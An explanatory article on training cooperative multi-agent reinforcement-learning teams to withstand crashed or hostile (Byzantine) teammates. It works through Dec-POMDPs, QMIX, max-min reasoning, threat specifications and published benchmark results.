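# Training cooperative agents against adversarial or Byzantine teammates

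## How cooperative agents learn, and what a bad teammate changes

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL), several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a simulated soldier, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Researchers usually train the whole team together in a simulator before deploying it. Agents trained this way come to rely on one another, which makes the team vulnerable when a member breaks down or falls under hostile control.

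### The standard model of a team task

Most work in the field describes a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by the tuple

$$\langle \mathbb{I}, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of world states, and $A_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s possible actions. The function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ (one action per agent). The reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is a single number for the whole team. $O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. An episode, or one run of the task, lasts $\mathcal{H}$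 steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, all agents act at once, each based only on what it has seen itself. The world then changes, each agent receives its own partial view of the result, and the team receives one reward.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes the form $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$ given the agent's history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. A joint policy $\pi$ is one such rule for each agent. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and the team's objective is to make its expected value as large as possible:

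$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Some researchers simplify by letting each agent react only to its latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Memory matters even more when a teammate may be disloyal, because one odd action is weak evidence and an agent without memory can't combine it with earlier observations.

Nobody expects to solve a large Dec-POMDP exactly, because the problem is NEXP-complete, which means roughly that the worst-case effort grows doubly exponentially. Practical methods therefore train agents on sampled episodes, so the agents learn only about the kinds of situation that appear in those episodes.

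### Training together, acting alone

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks. During training, the algorithm may use anything the simulator supplies, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and applies the term to any method that learns from information the agents will lack during execution.

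Actor-critic methods put that extra information into a critic. Each agent has an actor, the neural network that serves as its policy. The critic $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is a separate network that estimates the return the team will earn if, after joint history $\mathbf{h}$, it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and then carries on with its current policies. After each step the algorithm computes an error,

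$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') - Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, minus the earlier estimate. It adjusts the critic to shrink this error. It then adjusts each actor so that actions the critic rates highly become more probable, following the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big].$$

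Deployed agents use their actors without the critic. Two algorithms in this family, MADDPG and MAPPO, appear often in work on robustness. MAPPO limits how much a single update can change a policy, which keeps learning stable.

Value decomposition does without separate actors. Each agent learns a score $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each of its own actions, and the algorithm combines these scores into one team value, $Q_{tot}$, which it trains against the shared reward. The simplest version, VDN, adds the scores up. In QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, a small mixing network replaces the sum. Its weights are never negative, so that

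$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's score can then never lower the team's score, $Q_{tot}$. So when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, together they pick the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, and they no longer need the mixing network after training.

QMIX cannot represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues give a two-agent example: the team earns 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ. Each agent does best by matching the other, so no single ranking of its own actions is correct. If both choosing A earned 0 instead, B would be better whatever the partner did, and QMIX could represent the game, though VDN still could not.

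### Worst cases and equilibrium

The game theory needed here fits in one small table. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) uses an old example called the climbing game. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell where they meet.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
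| **Top** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Two loyal agents earn the most, 11, by choosing bottom and left. That pair is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Middle and centre, worth 7, is also an equilibrium, and learning algorithms tend to find this one instead. Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine algorithms on episodes of 25 rounds. The algorithms' average returns were between 170 and 195, close to the 175 from always playing middle and centre and far below the 275 from always playing bottom and left. An agent that tries for the 11 while its partner is still experimenting repeatedly gets −30.

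Now let agent 2 turn hostile. The game becomes zero-sum: whatever the team loses, the attacker gains. If agent 1 goes on choosing middle, the attacker chooses left, and an episode that was worth 175 is worth −750. Agent 1 needs a different rule, which is to find the worst outcome of each choice and take the choice whose worst outcome is best. Top guarantees 0, while middle and bottom guarantee only −30. This is max-min optimisation. For whole policies, with $\hat\pi$ for the attacker's policy, it reads

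$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\hat\pi} J(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

Agent 1 can guarantee more than 0 by randomising. If it plays top with probability 41/47 (about 87%) and bottom otherwise, its average payoff is at least 66/47 (about 1.4), whichever column the attacker chooses. The attacker can hold it to that average by playing left with probability 36/47 and centre otherwise. These two mixtures form the equilibrium of the zero-sum game, which has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Randomising may also be necessary in the full problem. A purely cooperative Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that this is no longer guaranteed once a teammate may be an adversary.

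Playing safe also lowers the team's payoff when nobody is hostile. If agent 1 plays its safe mixture, even a loyal partner that knows the probabilities can earn the team at most about 4.4 a round, by playing right, when the loyal pair could have earned 11.

### Byzantine teammates

In the example, agent 1 knew that its partner had turned. The harder case, and the usual one in this literature, is a Byzantine failure. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. The traitors stand for faulty components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system.

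Li and colleagues apply the idea to cooperative MARL. Any agent may malfunction or come under an attacker's control, and it may then take any action, including the worst possible one. The other agents do not know which agent is compromised or what it will do, so they can only infer each teammate's hidden type, loyal or compromised, from its behaviour.

Ordinary cooperative training does almost nothing to prepare agents for a disloyal teammate. Agents learn from episodes that their current team produced, and every member of that team is loyal and improving alongside the others. In many implementations the members share one set of network weights, so an agent's partners run the same network it does. The team comes to encounter only a narrow range of situations, in which everyone does roughly the expected thing. A disloyal teammate leads the team into states outside that range, where the networks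 are extrapolating and no reward has corrected their outputs.

The learning rules build in the same assumption. Amato stresses that a centralised critic estimates the value of the current set of policies. If it assigns a high value to holding an exposed position, that value depends on the current partners coming to help. QMIX goes further by taking the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ over joint actions when it computes the value of the next state, which amounts to assuming that every teammate will choose its best action from then on.

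Agents explore during training by occasionally acting at random, which helps their teammates learn to handle isolated mistakes but gives them hardly any practice against sustained sabotage. Suppose a teammate with ten available actions acts at random one step in twenty, and one of the ten is a harmful action it would not otherwise choose. The chance that it takes that action ten steps in a row is 0.005 to the tenth power, or about one in 10²³, whereas a hostile teammate can do so every time.

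An attacker can use the same tools that trained the team to search for situations the team never learned to handle. Li and colleagues observe that once the defenders' policies are fixed, they are part of the attacker's environment, so finding the most damaging behaviour is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

### The benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few simulated tasks, and their scores are not comparable with one another.

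The multi-agent particle environment, or particle world, is a set of small navigation tasks on a flat plane. In Spread, for example, the agents must distribute themselves over a set of landmarks. The score is the return, and its scale differs between tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms. On Spread, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, the best algorithm reached about −127 and the worst about −204. On the predator-prey task, where returns are positive, the best reached about 31. In the task called Adversary, the adversary is an opponent, whereas a Byzantine teammate is a member of the team. The study ran this opponent with a policy trained in advance.

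In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level. Agents collect an item by standing next to it and loading at the same time, and they succeed only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Robustness work such as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole team one shared reward for each item. Scores commonly run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the team collected everything. A team can score low even without an attack. On a 15-by-15 grid with three loyal agents and five items, Papoudakis and colleagues measured 0.89 for one actor-critic method and 0.09 for QMIX.

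The rules of LBF also limit what any defence can do. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a variant in which every item's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels. In that variant, a single agent that refuses to load reduces the return to zero, however well the others were trained. Robustness is possible only in tasks where the loyal agents can at least partly succeed without the disloyal ones.

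*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, the most elaborate of these benchmarks, which is built from the combat part of the video game StarCraft II. Each allied unit has its own agent, which can move, stop, attack an enemy within a range of 6 or, if the unit is medical, heal an ally. The agent sees only what is within a range of 9. The game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy army, so the enemy too is part of the environment. The 14 battles, or maps, range from even matches to lopsided ones such as five marines against six (5m_vs_6m) or six zealots against twenty-four zerglings.

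In SMAC, an agent can see the latest actions of allies within its sight range, which gives it some evidence of whether a teammate is disloyal. But it cannot tell a distant ally from a dead one, so a unit that deserts the fight looks the same as one that died in it.

The usual score on SMAC is the win rate, the share of battles in which the allies destroy the whole enemy army before time runs out. The agents train on a different measure, a reward for damage dealt to the enemy, with bonuses that *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) lists as 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. Published returns are usually on a smaller scale. On the five maps that Papoudakis and colleagues tested, the best average returns fell between about 18 and 21. They also found that a higher return does not always go with a higher win rate. A team under attack can still earn reward for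 damage in a battle it loses, so a defence may look better when judged by return than by win rate.

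## Specifying which teammates may fail, and how

A Byzantine teammate may take any action, but before training starts, a designer also has to decide how many team members an attacker can compromise at once and whether they stay compromised for the whole episode. The designer also has to specify how much control the attacker has over their actions, for how many steps, and what the attacker can see, as well as whether the defenders keep learning once deployed. Each of these choices changes which policy is best, and a team trained under one set of choices can do badly under another.

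### Type vectors and executed actions

The notation of Li and colleagues fits most of the published variants. A team of $N$ agents has a type vector $\theta = (\theta^1, \dots, \theta^N)$, with a 0 for each loyal agent and a 1 for each compromised one. At every step, each agent $i$ chooses an intended action $a^i$ from its trained policy. For each compromised agent, the attacker's policy $\hat\pi^i$ chooses another action, $\hat a^i$. The executed joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ then has the entries

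$$\bar a^i = \begin{cases} a^i & \text{if } \theta^i = 0,\\ \hat a^i & \text{if } \theta^i = 1. \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = (0,0,1,0,0)$, the attacker chooses agent 3's actions and the other four agents act as trained. The next state and the team's reward both depend on $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, the joint action actually taken, so the defenders learn from the effects of the attacker's actions as well as their own. When every entry of $\theta$ is 0, the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

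The attacker's policy takes $\theta$ as an input, so each compromised agent knows which others are compromised. The defenders don't know $\theta$, or even whether it contains a 1.

### How many members, and for how long

If an attacker can compromise at most $m$ of $N$ agents, the number of possible type vectors is $\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{N}{j}$. A team of five has one vector with no compromised members, five with one and ten with two, so there are 6 vectors if at most one member can be compromised, 16 if at most two can be, and $2^5 = 32$ if any number can be. For ten agents, the same counts are 11, 56 and 1,024.

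*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) uses the full set of vectors in a model called the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP. It argues that both usual ways of handling so many cases work poorly. Methods that train on every case train too little on each, so the attackers stay weak and the finished team remains vulnerable to a strong one. Methods that treat all agents as hostile avoid enumerating the cases but tend to produce overly pessimistic policies.

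The full set also includes cases that no training can help. Five agents have 31 possible vectors with at least one compromised member. Of these, 16 have a hostile majority, including one with no defenders. If a trainer samples evenly from the 31, more than half of its attacked episodes will have hostile majorities, which is a poor match for a designer who expects one robot in five to break down. If the trainer allows only one bad member, the team never practises against two attackers working together, and a good score against one attacker is poor evidence of how the team would do against two.

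A designer must also decide whether to judge the team by its average over type vectors or by its worst one. Li and colleagues are not quite consistent here. Their threat model lets the attacker select $\theta$, but their objective averages over a prior probability $p(\theta)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big],$$

where $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return under type vector $\theta$. The gap can be large. Suppose a team of five wins 90% of its battles when any of four members turns, but 10% when its medic does. The average is 74%, while an attacker that can choose its victim holds the team to 10%.

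Li and colleagues fix $\theta$ for the whole episode, so evidence about a teammate accumulates and an agent can sensibly form beliefs about who is loyal. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, let the attacker pick a new victim at every step. Their method, ROMANCE, trains the team against a varied population of such attackers. An agent that has just sabotaged the team may therefore be reliable one step later. A team trained with fixed types could learn to stop relying on a teammate after one short fault, or to trust one that behaves well at first but turns adversarial late in the episode.

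### How much control the attacker has

Full replacement of an agent's actions for a whole episode is the harshest assumption about a single teammate. Several models weaken it.

One way is to make control uncertain. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, suppose that the attacker controls the agent with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that the agent otherwise follows its original policy:

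$$\pi_{\text{executed}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{original}} + \epsilon\,\hat\pi.$$

This extends a single-agent model by Tessler and colleagues. It also limits the change in the victim's expected return to at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is weak for long tasks. No return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that means control on fewer than one step in 200.

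A small $\epsilon$ also keeps the states the agents visit close to the normal ones, so the attack is harder to notice. That makes the mixture a reasonable model of a partly successful hijack, but it models a takeover poorly because the attacker rarely keeps control for long. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the chance that the attacker controls the agent for ten given steps in a row is about one in ten million, so a team trained this way gets almost no practice against a teammate that stays hostile.

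M3DDPG is an early method that perturbs teammates' actions inside the critic. Li and colleagues describe it as treating every agent as adversarial but letting each shift its action only slightly. They also report that its evaluation used a single agent that took worst-case actions throughout, so the team faced fewer adversaries but larger deviations than it had trained for.

Yuan and colleagues ration the attack instead. In an episode, the attacker may change at most $K$ actions:

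$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat a^i_t \neq a^i_t\big] \le K.$$

Here $\hat a^i_t$ is the action agent $i$ executes at step $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when this action differs from the intended one. A teammate that stays hostile for 50 steps could change 50 actions, so a small $K$ describes brief interference.

The value of $K$ matters a good deal. Yuan and colleagues trained with $K = 8$ on the SMAC map 2s3z, where five units fight five, and then varied the budget at test time. These are the win rates:

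| Forced actions allowed in the test | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMANCE | 89.9% | 81.6% | 66.7% | 41.5% |
| QMIX, no adversarial training | 59.2% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.8% |

ROMANCE keeps a clear lead at every budget, but six forced actions beyond the training budget cut its win rate roughly in half. The test attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE's own attacker generator, so these results probably overstate its robustness somewhat.

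An attacker may also tamper with what agents see. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker splits the team into two groups, blanks out the parts of one group's observations that reveal the other group, and also changes actions. Whether the specification must list observation attacks separately depends on how many agents they affect. If only one agent's observations are corrupted, a Byzantine agent could have taken the same actions, so a team that withstands arbitrary actions from any one member is already covered. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where their team trained against hostile actions also held up against noisy observations, while a method designed for noisy observations failed against hostile actions. A one-agent specification does not cover an attack that blinds half the team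 at once.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs little access to the agents it targets. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) notes that attacks through another agent's behaviour require neither the victims' observations nor their network parameters. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which concerns a hostile opposing team, the attacker knows only how many opponents it faces and what it can see in its own partial view of the environment. Many customers may run the same frozen policy, so a weakness that an attacker finds in one copy is present in all of them.

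Whether Byzantine teammates see the team's planned action before they deviate can affect whether the team needs to randomise. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team with a central planner that announces a joint action, after which a hidden group of members may overwrite its own part. An insider attacker sees the planned action first, so it can choose a separate response to every combination of state and planned action. Against it, the team has an optimal plan that is deterministic. A blind attacker does not see the planned action and must choose one response per state, and the team may then need to randomise.

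The climbing game from the previous section shows the difference. Against a blind attacker, agent 1's safe mixture of top and bottom guarantees about 1.4 a round. An insider sees agent 1's choice before acting, and answers top with left, for a payoff of 0, and bottom with centre, for −30. The mixture plays bottom 6 times in 47, so it earns about −3.8 a round against an insider. Agent 1's best reply is to always play top, which guarantees 0. In this game, agent 1 loses at most 1.4 a round if it prepares for an insider and meets a blind attacker, but 3.8 if it makes the opposite mistake.

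Published methods differ in what the attacker knows when it acts, and papers do not always highlight this difference. Li and colleagues have attackers and defenders act simultaneously. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the attacker sees the full state and the intended joint action, which makes it an insider.

### The published specifications compared

| Specification | Who may be compromised | Effect on their actions | Duration | Attacker's information |
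|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | All other agents at once | Small shift towards the worst action | Every step | Whatever the critic uses in training |
| Bayesian formulation (Li and colleagues) | One unknown agent | Full replacement | Whole episode | The agent's own history and the type vector |
| ROMANCE (Yuan and colleagues) | Any agent; the victim can change at each step | Replacement, at most $K$ times | Until the budget runs out | Full state, intended actions, remaining budget |
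| Action-adversarial Dec-POMDP (*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*) | Any subset of agents | Full replacement | Whole episode | The agents' own histories and the type vector |
| Mixture (Liu and colleagues) | One named agent, or several acting jointly | Replacement with probability $\epsilon$ | Fresh draw at each step | The state |

The rows cannot all be ranked from mild to severe. The Bayesian formulation is a special case of the action-adversarial one, but neither it nor ROMANCE contains the other. Even with $K = 2$, a ROMANCE attacker can target two different agents, whereas a single fixed traitor is always the same agent but can misbehave for far longer. Readers therefore need to know which row a paper belongs to before they can interpret "robust" in its title.

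### Why a frozen team has a worst attacker

All of these specifications refer to a worst case, and for a frozen team one does exist. Suppose that agent $i$ is compromised and the others follow fixed policies. Write $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ for the other agents' actions and $\mathbf{h}^{-i}$ for their histories. From the attacker's side, the world moves with probabilities

$$\hat T(s, \hat a^i, s') = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i} \mid \mathbf{h}^{-i})\; T\big(s, (\hat a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i}), s'\big).$$

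The frozen defenders are part of the attacker's environment, and if they have memory, their histories are part of the state. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary single-agent problem with partial observations, and Li and colleagues rely on the known result that such a problem has an optimal policy, which here is the worst attacker the team can face. If several agents are compromised, they share a goal and each sees only part of the state, so their problem is a Dec-POMDP, which also has an optimal joint policy.

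Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this result for an attacker whose attack budget is limited. The attacker sees everything, so the state of its problem is the world state plus the remaining budget. At each step it either chooses a victim or waits. It is optimal only in these choices, because a fixed rule then makes the victim take the action its own network scores lowest, and another action might do more harm.

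A worst attacker exists, but it can be hard to find. Reinforcement learning may find only a mediocre attack, in which case the measured return under attack is higher than the true worst case. The search is harder with several coordinated attackers, because it is then as difficult as solving a general Dec-POMDP. Sun and Wang show that if their central planner reacts only to the current state and step, at least one worst attacker needs no memory either. If the planner uses its history, the attacker may need history as well, because the same state can lead to different behaviour later. Testing a team that has memory against a memoryless attacker may therefore miss the worst attack.

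### When the defenders keep learning

The argument above fails once the defenders' policies change during the attack, because the attacker no longer faces a fixed environment. This happens in two situations, which call for different defences.

In one threat model, compromised agents are present while the team is learning. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train by exchanging network parameters, where a hostile agent can corrupt what its neighbours learn by sending bad values. It cites a proof that learning optimal policies is generally impossible under these conditions. One common defence is the trimmed mean, in which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging the rest. This protects the exchange of parameters but doesn't help when a teammate abandons a task partway through.

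In the second, which Sun and Wang study, a team meets a hidden attacker after deployment and tries to adapt. In general, such a team can't learn a policy that is safe against the worst attack if it sees only its planned actions, the states and the rewards. For example, in a one-step game, agent 2 is compromised and agent 1 chooses A or B. The attacker has a harmless move, after which the team earns 1 either way, and a harmful move, after which one of the two choices earns 0. If the attacker always makes the harmless move, agent 1 never finds out which choice is dangerous. Whatever rule agent 1 follows, in some version of the game it makes the dangerous choice at least half the time on average, even though it has earned the maximum in every episode so far.

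Sun and Wang express this as an identity. Security regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the best achievable worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policies the team actually used. Return regret is the same shortfall measured against the rewards the team really received. Then

$$\text{security regret} = \text{return regret} + \text{response gap},$$

where the response gap measures how much milder the actual attacks were than the worst possible ones. Their algorithm keeps expected return regret growing no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, assuming an optimisation step that they do not show to be efficient. The team cannot observe the response gap. A long run of good results after deployment is thus compatible with a safe policy and also with an attacker that has been holding back.

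## Training for random failures, and why malice is harder

The way to prepare a team for a bad teammate with the least compute is to make members fail at random during training. In the notation of the previous section, the type vector $\theta$ is drawn at random, and a fixed rule, such as standing still or choosing every action with equal probability, replaces the attacker's policy $\hat\pi$. There is no attacker to train, so an episode takes about as much compute as one without failures.

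### How to add failures to training

The procedure works with any standard cooperative algorithm.

1. Decide what a failed member does. It can freeze, vanish from the environment or act at random.
2. At the start of each episode, draw the members that will fail, for instance by letting each one fail independently with probability $\alpha$. If failures can happen partway through the task, draw the time as well.
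3. Run the episode. Working members follow their policies, and the simulator overrides the actions of failed ones.
4. Update the working members' policies using the reward the team actually earned. Leave failed members out of the updates to their own actors, because forced actions carry no information about how good their policies are.
5. Adjust $\alpha$ if the plan calls for it, and repeat. Test the finished team both with and without failures.

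If each of $n$ agents fails independently with probability $\alpha$ per episode, at least one fails in a share $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ of episodes. For eight agents, that is about 8% when $\alpha = 0.01$ and 57% when $\alpha = 0.1$. At the lower rate the team gets little practice with failures, while at the higher rate it may struggle to learn the task.

### A coach that sets the crash rate

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to manage this rate. It starts with two agents on a 10-by-10 grid that must press two buttons within 20 steps. Each agent sees only its own position. Under plain QMIX, each agent learns to press the nearer button and then wanders, so if its partner freezes, the second button stays unpressed. An agent trained with crashes goes on to press both.

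In their framework, a virtual "coach" sets $\alpha$ before each episode, and a crashed agent stays crashed until the episode ends. They compare three rules for the coach. One keeps $\alpha$ fixed. Another starts at 0 and raises $\alpha$ by a constant amount each episode, up to 0.1 in the SMAC experiments. The third adapts to how well the team is doing:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,\big(\mathbb{1}[e_t \ge \beta] - \alpha_t\big)$$

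Here $e_t$ is the team's performance at the current crash rate $\alpha$, $\beta$ is a threshold and $\rho$ is a small step size. When the team reaches the threshold, $\alpha$ moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards 1, and when it falls short, $\alpha$ shrinks by the same fraction. The crash rate is therefore a running average of how often the team has recently met the threshold. With $\rho = 0.003$, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.1 in about 35 updates if the team meets the threshold every time.

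The adaptive coach also redraws the crashes if more than $n\alpha$ agents would fail, on the grounds that such episodes are too hard to learn from. The limit is presumably rounded up, since with eight agents and $\alpha = 0.1$ it would otherwise be 0.8, which rules out even a single crash.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules with QMIX on four SMAC maps, two of them their own, with crashed units acting at random. These are the average win rates over five training runs, with a crash rate of 0.10 in the test:

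| Crashes in training | 3s_vs_5z | 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 8m_vs_5z | 8s_vs_3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 43.6% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Fixed at 0.10 | 74.8% | 48.1% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Rising to 0.10 | 74.7% | 48.0% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Adaptive, with redrawing | 79.2% | 51.7% | 81.1% | 71.3% |

The adaptive coach comes first on every map, but this is weaker evidence for the adaptive rule than it looks, because the fixed-rate teams trained without redrawing. When Zhao and colleagues removed redrawing from the adaptive method too, it did worse than the fixed rate on three of the four maps. They also picked $\beta$ and $\rho$ by searching over several values, and the choice matters. On 3s_vs_5z, raising $\rho$ from 0.003 to 0.015 made the adaptive team do worse than all three fixed rates they tried, at every crash rate tested.

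Some of the improvement also has little to do with crashes. On 3s_vs_5z, at a test crash rate of 0.01, about 97% of battles contain no crash, but the win rate rose from 67.0% for plain QMIX to 88.6% for the adaptive coach. Better handling of crashes can explain at most 3 points of the gain. The rest must come from playing ordinary battles better, or from luck, since plain QMIX varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 15.5 points). Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that crashes help by making simple tactics fail more often, since an algorithm is less likely to search for a better tactic once a simple one wins.

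A fixed rate near the highest expected in use seems a sensible starting point. The adaptive rule seems worth trying only if there is time to tune it.

### When the survivors know who has failed

In the grid example, the surviving agent gets no sign that its partner has crashed. In physical systems, agents can often detect a crash because the failed robot stops responding to radio messages.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build that knowledge into the agents' inputs. They used MADDPG to train three predators to chase a prey, with no failures during training. The predators completed 87.2% of their tasks when none broke down, but only 38.2% when one broke down at the fifth step. In one such episode, the other two closed in on the prey but then got stuck moving about on the spot, and the prey escaped.

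Adding breakdowns to training creates two difficulties. A failed agent's observations become meaningless but still feed into the networks. Episodes also look much alike before a failure and very different afterwards, depending on who failed and when, so an algorithm that samples stored experience evenly wastes many updates on familiar situations. For the first difficulty, Shi and colleagues' method, AACFT, marks the failed agent's data with an extreme value. It handles the marked data using attention, a network component that learns how much weight to give each input. For the second, it replays an experience more often when the networks' current error on it is large.

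AACFT completed more tasks than M3DDPG in all three scenarios where Shi and colleagues compared them. M3DDPG trains agents to handle small harmful shifts in their teammates' actions, which is poor preparation for a teammate that stops altogether.

A team may not need to train with simulated failures if failed members simply disappear. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors, varying the team from one to eight drones between episodes. A team of five that loses a drone becomes a team of four, a size it has already trained at. They drew each team size with probability inversely proportional to the size, because every active drone adds its own experience at each step and large teams would otherwise dominate the data. About 37% of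 the episodes had a single drone and fewer than 5% had eight.

The resulting policies succeeded in about 99% or more of missions at every failure rate tested, whether or not their training had included failures. A policy trained only with five drones and no failures got sharply worse as the failure rate rose. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences between policies mean little. The sharp decline of the policy trained only with five drones is hard to attribute to chance.

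Both methods depend on the failure being visible. The drones immediately drop a failed teammate from their observations, and AACFT gives the survivors an explicit fault signal. A hostile teammate sends no such signal and keeps acting.

### A teammate with ten actions

Suppose a team faces a single decision whose payoff depends on which of ten actions a teammate takes. Nine of them earn the team 10, and the tenth earns −100. A loyal teammate always picks one of the nine. The team can instead guard against the bad action and earn 5 whatever the teammate does.

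Suppose the teammate fails 5% of the time. If it then acts at random, a failure is worth

$$\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot(-100) = -1$$

on average, so not guarding is worth $0.95 \cdot 10 + 0.05 \cdot (-1) = 9.45$. That is nearly twice the value of guarding, and a team trained on random failures correctly learns not to guard. If the teammate acts maliciously whenever it fails, it always picks the tenth action. Not guarding is then worth $0.95 \cdot 10 + 0.05 \cdot (-100) = 4.5$, and the team should guard. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but the best policy flips.

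Guarding against random failures is worthwhile only if the teammate fails more than 5/11 of the time, or about 45%. For malicious failures, the threshold is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The threshold for random failures is ten times higher because there are ten actions, and a randomly failing teammate picks the bad one only a tenth of the time.

This suggests exaggerating the failure rate in training, a simple fix that works in this example. Random failures at a rate of 50% also make not guarding worth 4.5, so the team learns to guard.

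The repair stops working when harm takes more than one step. Suppose the team loses 100 only if the teammate picks the bad action twice in a row, and otherwise earns 10. A teammate that acts at random does this 1% of the time, so even if it fails in every episode, not guarding is worth $0.99 \cdot 10 - 0.01 \cdot 100 = 8.9$. The team would not learn to guard at any rate of random failure, even though a malicious teammate that fails 5% of the time lowers the value of not guarding to 4.5.

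### What random failures leave out

Unlike a random failure, a hostile teammate can choose the worst action and when to take it. In most tasks a few moments matter far more than the rest, and a random failure usually misses them. A hostile teammate can also exploit how the others react, for instance by drawing them into a rescue that leaves them exposed.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that uses both timing and reactions. It predicts how much each possible strike would lower the team's estimated value over the next few steps and favours the most damaging moments. It first forces a bad action on one randomly chosen agent, then spends three steps attacking the teammates that would respond. The experiments compare plain QMIX with a version that trained while random agents took random actions at random steps. These are average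 win rates over six SMAC maps:

| Attack in the test | Plain QMIX | Trained on random attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Random | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| ROMANCE's learned attackers | 69.6% | 76.9% |
| Wolfpack | 39.4% | 63.5% |

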